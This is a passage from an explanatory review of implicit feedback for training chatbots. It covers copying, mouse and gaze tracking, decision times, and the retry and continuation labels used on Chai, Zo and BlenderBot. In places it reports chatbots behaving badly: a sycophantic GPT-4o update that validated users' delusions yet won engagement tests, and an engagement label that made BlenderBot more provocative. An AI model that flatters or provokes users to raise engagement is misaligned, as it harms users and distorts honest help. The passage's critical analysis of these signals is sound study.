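| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were small, but the model already followed instructions well, and the gains were larger when the conversations contained more feedback. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost 1.2 on the maths and coding prompts. That loss may be a mild form of what Liu and colleagues saw, since this method can also penalise an answer for missing a wish the user had not yet expressed.

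On these logs, Kleine Buening and colleagues compared self-distillation with the untrained model and with Qwen3-4B trained to imitate the logged answers. Imitation made the model much worse, halving its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. It was a weak baseline, because older GPT models had written those answers and more than half of the selected conversations contained dissatisfaction. The researchers did not compare self-distillation with preference pairs or a reward model built from the same follow-ups, so it is not clear which method uses them best.

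Old logs are also a poor fit for the method, which is meant to correct a model's own mistakes. The only tests on newly generated answers used simulated users, played by other language models. Qwen3-4B adapted to one such user, who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, within about 50 exchanges, and then beat its original version more than 85 percent of the time. Unlike real users, simulated users react consistently and on every turn.

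The method does not distinguish fair complaints from manipulative ones. If a user pushes for an unsafe answer or praises one, the method treats that message like any other follow-up, and the model may learn to give such answers without being pushed. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge this risk, especially for a model that keeps adapting to one person, and suggest that developers could add principles to the prompt that introduces the follow-up.

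## Copying, mouse movement and reading time

Most follow-up messages contain no clear judgement of the previous answer, and many users never send a follow-up. Users' behaviour while an answer is on the screen provides some of the missing feedback. Without asking them anything, a web page can record whether they copy the answer, scroll through it, move the mouse over it or abandon it halfway.

### What a copy event misses

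Copying suggests that a user wants the text for use elsewhere, but satisfied users often read an answer without copying it. A copy may also cover only part of an answer. If the user with the landlord letter copies just the last paragraph, a developer who labels the whole letter 1 would reward the stiff opening she left out. Users sometimes copy text because they doubt it, as when she pastes the letter into another chatbot to ask what is wrong with it. Similarly, programmers often accept a code suggestion just to see it with the editor's styling and then delete it, as Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *The RealHumanEval*.

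There is little public evidence on copying in deployed chat products. Even Wang and colleagues, who use copying as the main example for their correction method, tested the method on simulated copies. They took three public datasets of rated answers and randomly chose which well-rated answers to count as copied.

### Copied code and finished tasks

The best available measurement of copying comes from Mozannar and colleagues' study of 243 programmers, most of them computer science students. Each had 35 minutes to solve as many coding tasks as possible with no assistant, an autocomplete tool or a chat window. Participants copied code from 35.8 percent of the 1,055 messages the chat models sent. The rate in a general chatbot could be much lower, because these participants were there to write code and could not paste in text from outside the site.

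The study also compared copying with the time participants took to finish a task. Participants without an assistant took 400 seconds on average. The time figures below combine the chat and autocomplete versions of each model.

| Model | Time per task against no assistant | Chat messages copied |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 29% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 35% |

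Participants copied least from CodeLlama-34b, although those who chatted with it finished tasks about 23 percent faster than those who chatted with CodeLlama-7b (95 percent interval 3 to 39 percent). The three models ranked in the same order on copying, on the accept rate for autocomplete suggestions, and on participants' ratings of how helpful the assistant was, where CodeLlama-34b got 3.3 out of 10 and CodeLlama-7b got 4.2. CodeLlama-34b's chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models', and some participants complained about the wait.

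Mozannar and colleagues conclude that copying and accepting reflect how helpful programmers think a model is, but not necessarily how well they perform with it. The differences in copy rates were small enough to be chance, so the study doesn't support using copies to measure productivity, though a modest link is still possible. Whether accepted suggestions stayed in the code matched the time savings better. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 were more likely than those from CodeLlama-7b to remain during the minute after a participant accepted them.

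### Copying without checking

Copying can also be a sign of too much trust. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and gave 77 participants a quiz, an article to summarise and a trip to plan. They measured overreliance by how far the errors influenced participants' final work. Frequent copying and pasting, at about five or six actions a minute compared with one to three, went with high overreliance. Participants with lower overreliance often edited text after pasting it. A developer who rewarded every copy would therefore reward plausible errors, with many of the labels coming from users who failed to notice them.

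The ability to copy also changes what people ask for. In an experiment in *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), learners who could copy and paste used a chatbot more, mainly to ask for solutions to practice questions. They covered more topics but understood them less well, and their overall learning did not change.

People can also borrow heavily without copying. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), 393 participants wrote an essay about a town's polluted water, most of them with access to a chatbot for at least part of the time. Few copied its text, but between 64 and 94 percent of those with access wrote essays that overlapped with its answers. Some overlap was inevitable because the chatbot and the participants worked from the same seven documents, but a log of copy events would still have missed most of the chatbot's influence.

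### Why reading time depends on length

Reading time is available for every answer a user opens, but it is easy to misinterpret. A user who spends 60 seconds on one answer and 30 seconds on another may not have preferred the first.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 300 words | 100 words |
| Reading time | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time per word | 0.2 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

Users spend more total time reading answer A but more time per word on answer B. A's total is higher partly because longer texts take longer to read, so a reward model trained on total time would score longer answers higher, and the assistant would learn to write more.

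Reading time divided by length is still ambiguous, because a reader may slow down when a passage interests her or when it is badly written. She may also stop early. If she gave up on answer A after 150 words, she spent 0.4 seconds on each word she read, so A scores higher again even though she abandoned it. A developer needs to know how far she read as well as how long she took.

### Recording where readers look and point

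Chang and colleagues recorded both. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the data of 59 after removing 24 whose written summaries were weak. Each worker chose topics from a list of popular Wikipedia pages and asked chatbots at least three questions about each. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3, generated the answers. For 695 of the 1,336 questions, workers saw two answers side by side and chose the better one. For the rest, they saw one answer, scored it and compared it with the previous answer.

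The website stored the mouse's position and an estimate of where the worker was looking about ten times a second. The gaze estimate came from an ordinary webcam, which each worker had to calibrate first. The researchers used these records to calculate how long the worker spent on each answer, what share of the reading time that was, the furthest character reached, and how far through the answer that character was. They excluded periods when workers seemed to be typing or rating.

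Some workers read steadily to the end, some turned back partway, and some hardly read the answer at all. On average, they paid most attention to the beginning of an answer. The mouse followed the eyes closely on medium and long answers, because workers had to move the pointer into the text box to scroll, but the two were only weakly related on short answers. Workers differed in how they used the rating scale, and they rarely changed their score within a session. Reading behaviour explained only about 5 percent of the variation in the scores of single answers.

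### Predicting the choice

Choices between two answers were easier to predict. The researchers compared a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, with language models that saw only the question and the two answers. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, text only, no training | 53.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, text only, no training | 55.0% |
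| Best text model trained on the workers' choices | 55.8% |
| Random forest, all features | 60.7% |
| Random forest, 50 best features without the mouse | 60.9% |
| Random forest, 50 best features without gaze | 62.7% |
| Random forest, 50 best features | 64.2% |

The text models did badly partly because all four chatbots wrote competent answers on subjects the workers did not know well. Chang and colleagues did not test a classifier that used only answer length, but they included length as a feature, and the forest gave it much less weight than mouse and gaze behaviour.

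The 64.2 percent is probably too high because the researchers picked the 50 best features using all 695 comparisons, including those they then tested the classifier on. The 60.7 percent from the full set of features avoids this problem and is still about five points better than the text models. With 695 comparisons, sampling error alone is nearly two points.

The forest lost little accuracy without the webcam. This may be the most useful result for a company, since any website can record mouse movements but few users would agree to have their eyes tracked. Chang and colleagues warn that work like theirs could encourage companies to track users without consent.

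### Training on mouse movement

The researchers then turned each classifier's predictions into preference pairs. They trained eight small language models, first to imitate the collected answers and then with a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, which gives more weight to confident predictions. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers to 300 test questions from 1 to 10, before and after the DPO training.

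| Source of the preference pairs | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | 0.11 |
| Text model | 0.12 |
| Random forest without the mouse | 0.11 |
| Random forest with mouse and gaze | 0.19 |
| Random forest without gaze | 0.35 |

The paper's two main results, 64 percent accuracy and a near-tripling of the gain from training, come from different classifiers. The most accurate one, which used mouse and gaze data, gave a gain of 0.19. The largest gain came from the version without gaze data, which did better than the text model's labels for six of the eight language models. Chang and colleagues suspect that the forest with gaze data fitted webcam noise.

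Oddly, the forest's predictions of the workers' choices trained the models better than the choices themselves. The researchers think this is because the forest attaches a probability to each prediction, while a click doesn't show how sure the worker was. But they also used ordinary DPO for the workers' choices, so the comparison changes both the labels and the training method. The standard errors, about 0.05 averaged over test questions, don't show how much the gains would vary with a different group of workers.

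In a small test on 30 questions, human judges rated one model's answers 0.38 points higher after training on the forest's labels, but no higher after training on the text model's labels. The forest in this test used gaze data, and the judges agreed only weakly with one another.

The forest needs the reader's mouse movements as input, so unlike an ordinary reward model, it cannot score a new answer until someone has read it. A developer would have to either show users new answers in every round of training or use the forest to label old conversations, as the researchers did, and train a text-based reward model on the labels.

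### Decision time and strength of preference

When a product shows two answers, it can also record how long the user takes to choose. Psychologists often explain such times with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person first takes in both options, which takes some encoding time, and then gathers evidence until the balance in favour of one option reaches a threshold. The evidence builds up quickly when one option is much better, but it fluctuates when the two are nearly equal, so the decision takes longer.

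Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard version with simple formulas. If r is the difference in value between the options and a is the threshold, then

P(choosing the better option) = 1 / (1 + e^−2ar)

average decision time = a · tanh(ar) / r

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If r is 0, the average time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score difference of 2ar. Setting a to 1 gives these values:

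| Score difference | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

In the last two rows, users pick the better option almost every time, so their choices barely distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one. Decision time, however, halves between those rows. At the top of the table, decision time adds little information. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reaches the same conclusion and gives the example of an online shop where people skip nearly every product. There, a quick skip suggests a firmer dislike than a slow one.

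Strength of preference also matters when users disagree. Suppose 70 percent of users slightly prefer answer A (r = 0.5) and 30 percent strongly prefer answer B (r = 2 in B's favour). Under the formula, A gets about 52 percent of the votes, although the average preference favours B by 0.25. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can recover the average by giving faster votes more weight, even if each anonymous user votes only once. The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, because otherwise a cautious person's slow vote would look like indifference. The researchers tested it on simulated data and on people's choices between money now and money later.

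Response times are harder to interpret for text than for images. Sawarni and colleagues, who tested their method on images, note that encoding time may depend on the text in language tasks. Someone comparing two 300-word letters may read for two minutes and decide in five seconds, so small changes in reading speed would obscure the decision time. In a chat product, some of the fastest clicks come from people dismissing the question, and a naive drift-diffusion analysis would count those clicks as the strongest preferences.

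The one direct test on language data found no benefit from response times. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to give larger score differences to comparisons that annotators decided faster. Some people are quicker than others, so the method ranks times only within groups, such as one annotator's judgements. With simulated response times, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61 to 83 percent as much data. With real times from MultiPref, a set of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, it performed poorly. The annotators also explained their choices and answered other questions about each pair, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this extra work obscured the decision time.

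In the same data, agreement among annotators indicated the strength of a preference better. Four people had judged each pair, and ranking the pairs by how much the annotators agreed raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a public test, by 3.0 points. A chat product seldom has this information, because it usually shows each pair of answers to only one user.

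## Retries, conversation length and return visits on Chai

Tracking a reader's mouse or gaze takes special recording, but any chat product can log when a user asks for another reply, stops writing or comes back. Chai, an app for talking to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, trained on such records early and at scale. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, assume that people who enjoy a chatbot's replies will talk to it for longer and return more often. That assumption suits an entertainment app but is much less safe for an assistant that people use to finish a task.

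### Three labels from one conversation

Chai's dataset holds 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. For each reply it records how many messages the user sent afterwards and whether she retried it. The researchers turned these records into three alternative reward labels:

- **Continued:** 1 if the user sent at least K more messages, otherwise 0.
- **Not retried:** 1 if the user did not ask for another version, otherwise 0.
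- **Both:** 1 if the user sent at least K more messages and did not retry, otherwise 0.

Suppose a user chats with a pirate captain bot, retries the bot's second reply and leaves after its fifth. With K set to 2, the labels are as follows.

| Label | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not retried | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

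Choosing K requires guessing how many replies it takes to lose a user. Irvine and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 and found that 2 worked better than 1 but higher values did not help. Their paper gives the improvement from 1 to 2 as "X%", one of several unfilled placeholders.

For each label, the researchers trained a reward model to predict the probability that the label was 1. They built it on GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which they had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. When a user wrote a message, GPT-J produced four replies, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest.

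Meta trained its assistant on the replies its heart model scored highest, so habits that earned hearts could become more common with every round of training. Chai only selected among four replies from a chatbot whose parameters it left unchanged, so the selection could make a phrase at most about four times as common.

### Half-day tests of conversation length

For the first round of A/B tests, the researchers randomly assigned new and existing users to either the plain chatbot or the same chatbot with a reward model. They followed each group for twelve hours, or longer if the group had produced fewer than 20,000 conversations, and compared average conversation length.

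The continuation label did best, as expected, since the test measured continuation. With 12 million training examples, it lengthened conversations by 51 percent, compared with 21 percent for the retry label. Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while a tenfold larger reward model added only 5.

Chai also asks users to rate 5 percent of replies from one to four stars, which gave the researchers an explicit signal to compare with users' behavior. About 84 percent of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2 percent, within the margin of error. Models trained to predict at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by 8.7 and 9.8 percent, so the ratings were more useful for avoiding bad replies than for finding the best ones.

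Slower replies offset some of these gains. When the researchers added one second of delay to each reply, conversations became 3 percent shorter, and two seconds made them 6 percent shorter. Choosing among 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by about 14 percent but required four times as much computing, so the researchers stayed with four.

Average conversation length is an awkward measure on an app like Chai because a few conversations are extremely long. On one day in October 2022, half of all conversations had ten messages or fewer, while one in a thousand had more than 5,000. A 5,000-message conversation adds as much to the total as 500 ten-message conversations, so a few devoted users could decide the result of a test. To avoid this, Irvine and colleagues averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. But if a better reply extends a conversation from 95 messages to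 105, that conversation is no longer counted, which lowers the average.

### Thirty days of return visits

For the second round, the researchers assigned new users to four groups of at least 10,000: one with no reward model and one for each of the three labels. Each group kept the same system for thirty days. Day-30 retention was the share of users who used the app on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. This test counts each user once, so it avoids the problem in Meta's heart experiment, which treated many prompts from the same person as independent evidence.

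| Label | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| Not retried | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

These gains are relative to the group with no reward model, and the paper does not report that group's retention. If, hypothetically, 10 percent of its users had come back on day 30, the other groups would have had about 11.2, 12.5 and 13.0 percent. The gains grew over the month, by roughly the same amount each time the number of days doubled, so a one-week test would have understated them.

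The paper's abstract reports that the method lengthens conversations by up to 70 percent, "which translates to" a retention gain of more than 30 percent, but the table doesn't support that link. The label that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least, and the group with the 30 percent retention gain had conversations only 17 percent longer.

If the margins are standard errors, the retry label leads the continuation label by two to three standard errors, depending on how one treats the shared comparison group. That is decent evidence from a single experiment. The combined label leads the retry label by only about one standard error, which could easily be chance.

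### Why the retry label did better on retention

Irvine and colleagues did not test why the retry label did better. They had wondered whether it might improve retention in a way unrelated to conversation length, and their results are consistent with that but don't explain it. Users retrying fewer bad replies can't account for the difference, because the continuation label reduced retries by slightly more.

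A more plausible explanation is that the continuation label contains more errors. The last replies in every conversation get a 0, whether the user was bored or simply had to leave. Chai limits users who don't pay to 70 messages a day, and the researchers found a spike in conversations of exactly that length. The reply to the seventieth message gets a 0 because the app stopped the conversation. A retry is easier to attribute, since the user is asking to replace one particular reply.

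The continuation label may also favour the wrong replies. If the captain ends the scene with a satisfying victory, the user may close the app and return tomorrow. If he hears a knock at the cabin door and asks what she wants to do, she will probably answer. A reward model trained to predict whether the user will send another message would favour the second reply. Users might enjoy such replies for an evening but tire of them within a month, which would fit longer conversations and a smaller gain in retention. The researchers could have checked this by counting questions and cliffhangers in the chosen replies, but they published no such analysis.

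### What a retry can mean

Irvine and colleagues assume that a user who retries was not satisfied with the reply. That is often true, as when a roleplay character forgets the name of the user's character or a letter to a landlord comes out too stiff. But the user may also have liked the first reply and been curious what else the character would do, which is part of the fun in an entertainment app. Someone who asks for a cat's name may retry ten times to collect ideas. Someone who asks for a drug dosage may retry to check that the number stays the same, and a matching answer would be reassuring.

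What the user does after a retry usually helps explain why she retried. If she retries once and continues from the second reply, she probably preferred it. If she goes back to the first, she preferred that one, and labeling it 0 gets her preference backwards. Chai's label doesn't reflect which reply she kept, although recording that choice would yield a preference pair. Such pairs would still be flawed, because a user who stops after the fifth attempt may have given up rather than found a reply she liked.

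The absence of a retry is also ambiguous, but it causes fewer labelling errors than the absence of a copy. Suppose 80 of every 100 replies satisfy users, and users retry five of the other 20. The label "not retried" is then wrong for 15 of 95 replies if it is taken to mean the user was satisfied. In the earlier copying example, a developer who treated every uncopied reply as bad mislabelled more than half of them. Users retry only a minority of bad replies and copy only a minority of good ones, but most replies from a decent chatbot are good, so missing copies mislabel more replies.

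### What leaving can mean

Conversations most often end in abandonment, meaning that the user leaves without any further reaction. Other records can help distinguish a user who has sent the letter to her landlord from one who has given up on it. Copying the whole letter right before leaving suggests success, while leaving after two complaints, or opening a new conversation an hour later with the same request in different words, suggests failure. If she goes to a competitor's chatbot instead, the log shows only that she left.

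Return visits are ambiguous in the same way, but over a longer period. A user may return the next day because the letter the chatbot helped her write to her landlord worked and she now wants help with a tenancy form, or because the landlord replied that the letter cited the wrong law.

The meaning of these signals depends on what the product is for. Brinkman and Grudin (2024), in *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, give typical conversation lengths for three types of software: one to three exchanges for assistants such as Siri, three to seven for customer-service bots, and no limit for companions. A conversation of ten exchanges is therefore short for a companion, but probably means that something has gone wrong with a customer-service bot. ChatGPT is difficult to classify this way. Brinkman and Grudin group it with the companions because it can sustain long conversations on any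 topic, but many people use it for quick answers.

| Behaviour | In an entertainment app | In a task assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversation | probably enjoyment, possibly compulsion | a big task, or repeated failure at a small one |
| Retry | dislike, or play | a bad answer, a check, or a wish for options |
| Leaving after one reply | probably boredom | often success |
| Return the next day | enjoyment or habit | usefulness, or unfinished business |

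Chai's labels can't be applied directly to an assistant. A continuation label would penalize a reply that solved the user's problem in one message, and it would reward a draft letter with the date missing, because the user would have to write back to ask for the date.

### Long conversations and few visits on Zo

Even with a companion chatbot, a long conversation doesn't always mean that the user will return. Microsoft ran Zo, a chatbot with the persona of a 21-year-old woman, on Facebook Messenger, Kik and GroupMe from late 2016 to early 2019. Brinkman and Grudin studied the complete logs of 2,000 of its users, chosen to cover a wide range of behaviour. They counted a new session after more than 30 minutes of silence from the user.

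The 10% of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than other users, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones. Brinkman and Grudin connect this to Zo's lack of memory, since people who had confided in Zo found that it remembered nothing the next day. They also ask whether designers should encourage long conversations if this could lead to fewer visits, and acknowledge that correlations can't answer that.

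Part of the pattern may come from how averages are calculated. A user who tried Zo once and exchanged 80 messages has an average session length of 80. A user with 40 sessions would have to average 80 messages across all of them to match her. The group with the longest average sessions would therefore include many people with only one or two sessions, even if long conversations had no effect on whether users returned.

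Brinkman and Grudin also sorted users by their apparent reason for talking to Zo, and across these groups the two measures often rise together.

| Main reason for using Zo | Sessions per user | Exchanges per session |
|---|---|---|
| Games and other built-in skills | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Testing what Zo could do | 3.4 | 21.1 |
| Friendship | 12.2 | 22.8 |
| Treating Zo as a girlfriend | 10.2 | 40.4 |

People who wanted a friend had sessions about as long as those of people testing Zo but more than three times as many sessions, so session length alone would not have distinguished the two groups. The categories are loose, though. Between three and seven judges read each log, and the first three agreed on the category for only a fifth of the users.

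People who did little but curse at Zo were more engaged than average, and many kept cursing during timeouts, when it refused to reply. In one six-day attack, more than 900 people whom Microsoft's analysts had identified as trolls sent almost 200,000 messages trying to get Zo to say something offensive. A continuation label would have marked nearly all of the replies these trolls received as good.

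### OpenAI on time spent and return visits

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it judges ChatGPT by whether users leave "having done what you came for", not by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence that the product is useful.

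For an assistant, return rate is a better measure than conversation length. It doesn't penalise a quick answer, and a user whose letter failed has a reason to try something else next time. But it can still reward the wrong qualities. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation into the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. It reports that the update won its A/B tests because users came back more often. It also reports that daily and weekly return rates were the main measures of success under ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, and that a later goal was to have 5 percent more daily users by the end of 2025. OpenAI's own explanation of the episode does not single out return visits.

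OpenAI repeated its position in January 2026, when it announced plans to test advertising in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026): "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic that works on technology policy, offered a cynic's translation, in which OpenAI will optimise first for retention, then for turning users into paying customers, and then for revenue from each of them. The pledge does not rule that out. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* cites record numbers of daily and weekly users, and its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) treats more frequent use as a sign that adoption is deepening.

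OpenAI's most recent figures on time spent come from its first report on teenagers, published on 7 October 2026. Teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2 percent chat with it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that more than 80 percent of the teenagers with such long sessions had made at least one request related to learning. A long session may therefore be homework, although a single such request in three hours was enough to count.

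In the same report, OpenAI counts a user leaving as a success. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has shown reminders to take a break during long sessions. In nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder appeared, the user paused or stopped within five minutes. Chai's continuation label would have given a 0 to the last reply in each conversation that stopped. The figure doesn't show that the reminders work, because some users would have stopped anyway. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have to withhold the reminder from a random group of users and compare how soon each group stopped.

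## Reply length and sentiment in BlenderBot's logs

Chai's labels record whether a user wrote again, but not what she wrote. Pang, Roller and colleagues also used the length and sentiment of her next message in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023). They studied logs from BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta ran as a public experiment. They tested six labels on the same logs with the same method, so their results show how the choice of signal changes a chatbot's behaviour.

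### Who talked to BlenderBot

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the public in August 2022 as a research prototype. The aim, set out in *BlenderBot 3* (2022), was to study how a model could keep improving from conversations with ordinary users. Only adults in the United States who agreed that Meta could release their conversations for research could take part. Pang and colleagues used 3.1 million chatbot messages and 3.1 million user messages, written between August 2022 and January 2023.

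Many of these users were trying to provoke the chatbot. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, and about a quarter of conversations met that test. After the launch, many users brought up divisive politics, Facebook or Meta's chief executive. The researchers saw much less of this in a small trial before the press coverage, when visitors came through an ad. A model trained on these logs will therefore partly learn how people react when they are trying to provoke a chatbot.

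Users also gave a thumbs-up to about 2 percent of the chatbot's messages and a thumbs-down to another 2 percent. Paid judges said 89.7 percent of the thumbs-up messages were good, compared with 82.5 percent of unrated ones. They often disagreed with a thumbs-down, and said 38 percent of the messages that users had marked off-topic were good. A small BlenderBot improved little when Xu and colleagues trained it directly on these ratings, but it improved more when they first trained a reward model on them and used that model to label every message. Pang and colleagues instead took their labels from the user's next message, which gave them a label for every reply.

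### Six labels for one reply

Each label is 1 or 0 for a single message from the chatbot, and depends only on what the user did next.

- **Replied:** 1 if the user sent another message.
- **20 words:** 1 if the next message has at least 20 words.
- **5 words:** 1 if it has at least five words.
- **Non-negative:** 1 if it has at least five words and a sentiment model classes it as positive or neutral.
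- **Positive:** 1 if it has at least five words and the sentiment model classes it as positive.
- **Joy:** 1 if it has at least five words and an emotion model classes it as joy, not as anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise or neutral.

The sentiment and emotion models, which other researchers had built, struggled with very short messages. Pang and colleagues added the five-word minimum for that reason, and because they took such messages as a sign that the user did not want to engage.

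The invented messages below could all follow a remark about the user's dog. The last three columns assume that the models classify the tone as a person would.

| User's next message | Replied | 20 words | 5 words | Non-negative | Positive | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Haha, love it!" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "That's lovely, my dog does exactly the same thing" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
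| "I live in Ohio with two dogs" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "You keep changing the subject. I asked about my dog, and now you're telling me about politics again. What is wrong with you?" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (user leaves) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average message to BlenderBot had about ten words, so the 20-word label marks unusually long ones. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a long message can be a tirade, and the complaint is the only message in the table labeled 1 on this measure.

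The researchers also tried labels that covered the rest of the conversation, such as the number of messages the user sent afterward or the total number of words in them. They dropped these labels because classifiers predicted them with less than 60 percent accuracy, which suggests that it is hard to predict from a single reply how the rest of a conversation will go. They also dropped a label for anger or disgust, which a classifier predicted with only about 55 percent accuracy.

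### Picking one of twenty replies

For each label, the researchers trained a separate classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model with about 355 million parameters. Each classifier reads the conversation so far and the chatbot's reply, and estimates the probability that the label is 1. On a test set with equal numbers of 1s and 0s, accuracy ranged from 60 percent for the non-negative label to 76 percent for the 20-word label. As with Meta's heart model, some of that accuracy probably comes from what the user has already written, not from the reply.

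The researchers did not retrain the chatbot. A 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot wrote 20 replies to the same conversation, and the classifier picked the one it scored highest, much as Chai's reward model picked from four. The public site had run a 175-billion-parameter version, so the classifiers had mostly learned from reactions to a different model's replies.

Most messages get an answer, so the "replied" label provided the classifier little basis for choosing between replies. The classifier gave the ordinary BlenderBot's replies an average probability of 95.7 percent of being answered, compared with 99.9 percent for the replies it picked. For the 20-word label, the average rose from 33 to 71 percent. Picking the highest-scoring reply guarantees a rise, so these figures don't show that users would have written more.

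### A 12-point lead with a wide margin

Crowdworkers compared each picked reply with the ordinary BlenderBot's reply to the same conversation. The instructions defined a good reply as sensible, engaging and friendly, and allowed a tie. Five people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons that picked replies won minus the percentage they lost. The other columns give the share of replies that GPT-3.5 judged to have each property.

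| How the reply was picked | Lead (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% | 11.5% |
| BlenderBot's own probability | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% | 13.5% |
| Replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% | 16.0% |
| 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% | 13.0% |
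| Non-negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% | 14.5% |
| Positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% | 11.0% |
| Joy | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% | 12.0% |

Replies picked with the 20-word label won 43 percent of comparisons and lost 31 percent, a lead of 12 points. Those picked with the joy label won 36.5 percent and lost 27 percent, a lead of 9.5 points. The rest were ties. With 200 comparisons per label, each lead has a standard error of about 6 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from just above 0 to about 24 points for the 20-word label and from about −1 to 20 for joy. Pang and colleagues mark both leads as significant at the 5 percent level. For joy, that holds only under a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that the new replies are worse. The 2.5-point difference between the leads is much too small to rank the labels.

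The true leads are probably smaller than those in the table. The researchers first collected 100 comparisons for each label and added another 100 only where the lead looked large enough. Labels that did well by chance in the first round were therefore more likely to get a second, and their totals include the first-round results.

Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to users' reactions. Picking the reply that BlenderBot itself gave the highest probability produced a 3-point lead. Against those replies, the 20-word label led by 7.5 points and joy by 4, and either lead could be due to chance.

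### Provocation, cheerfulness and questions

The "replied" label made the chatbot more provocative without making it better. Controversial replies rose from 17 to 24.5 percent, and Pang and colleagues suggest that a provocative message may prompt the user to reply again. The classifier could have learned this link from the adversarial conversations in the logs, which were about 14 percent longer than the others and so contained slightly more replies labelled 1. Users' messages in those conversations were a little shorter on average, which may help explain why the 20-word label did not increase controversial replies.

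Pang and colleagues conclude from these labels together that signals based on conversation length tend to produce more controversial and unfriendly messages, but the "replied" label accounts for most of the rise in controversy. Unfriendly replies rose from 9 to 12.5 percent with the "replied" label and with the 20-word label, though that is a difference of seven replies out of 200, well within chance.

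The improvement from the joy label is better supported. The label halved controversial replies, from 17 to 8.5 percent, a drop of about 2.6 standard errors, and the positive label cut them almost as much. Pang and colleagues note that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as a user's anger about an injustice. The joy label has a similar problem with grief, because a kind question about a user's late father gets a 0 if she answers sadly.

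GPT-3.5's labels for the rarer properties may be unreliable. The researchers accepted its labels if more than 90 percent of them matched their own on 50 replies. Only about 9 percent of the ordinary BlenderBot's replies were unfriendly, so a model that never labelled a reply unfriendly would have come close to passing.

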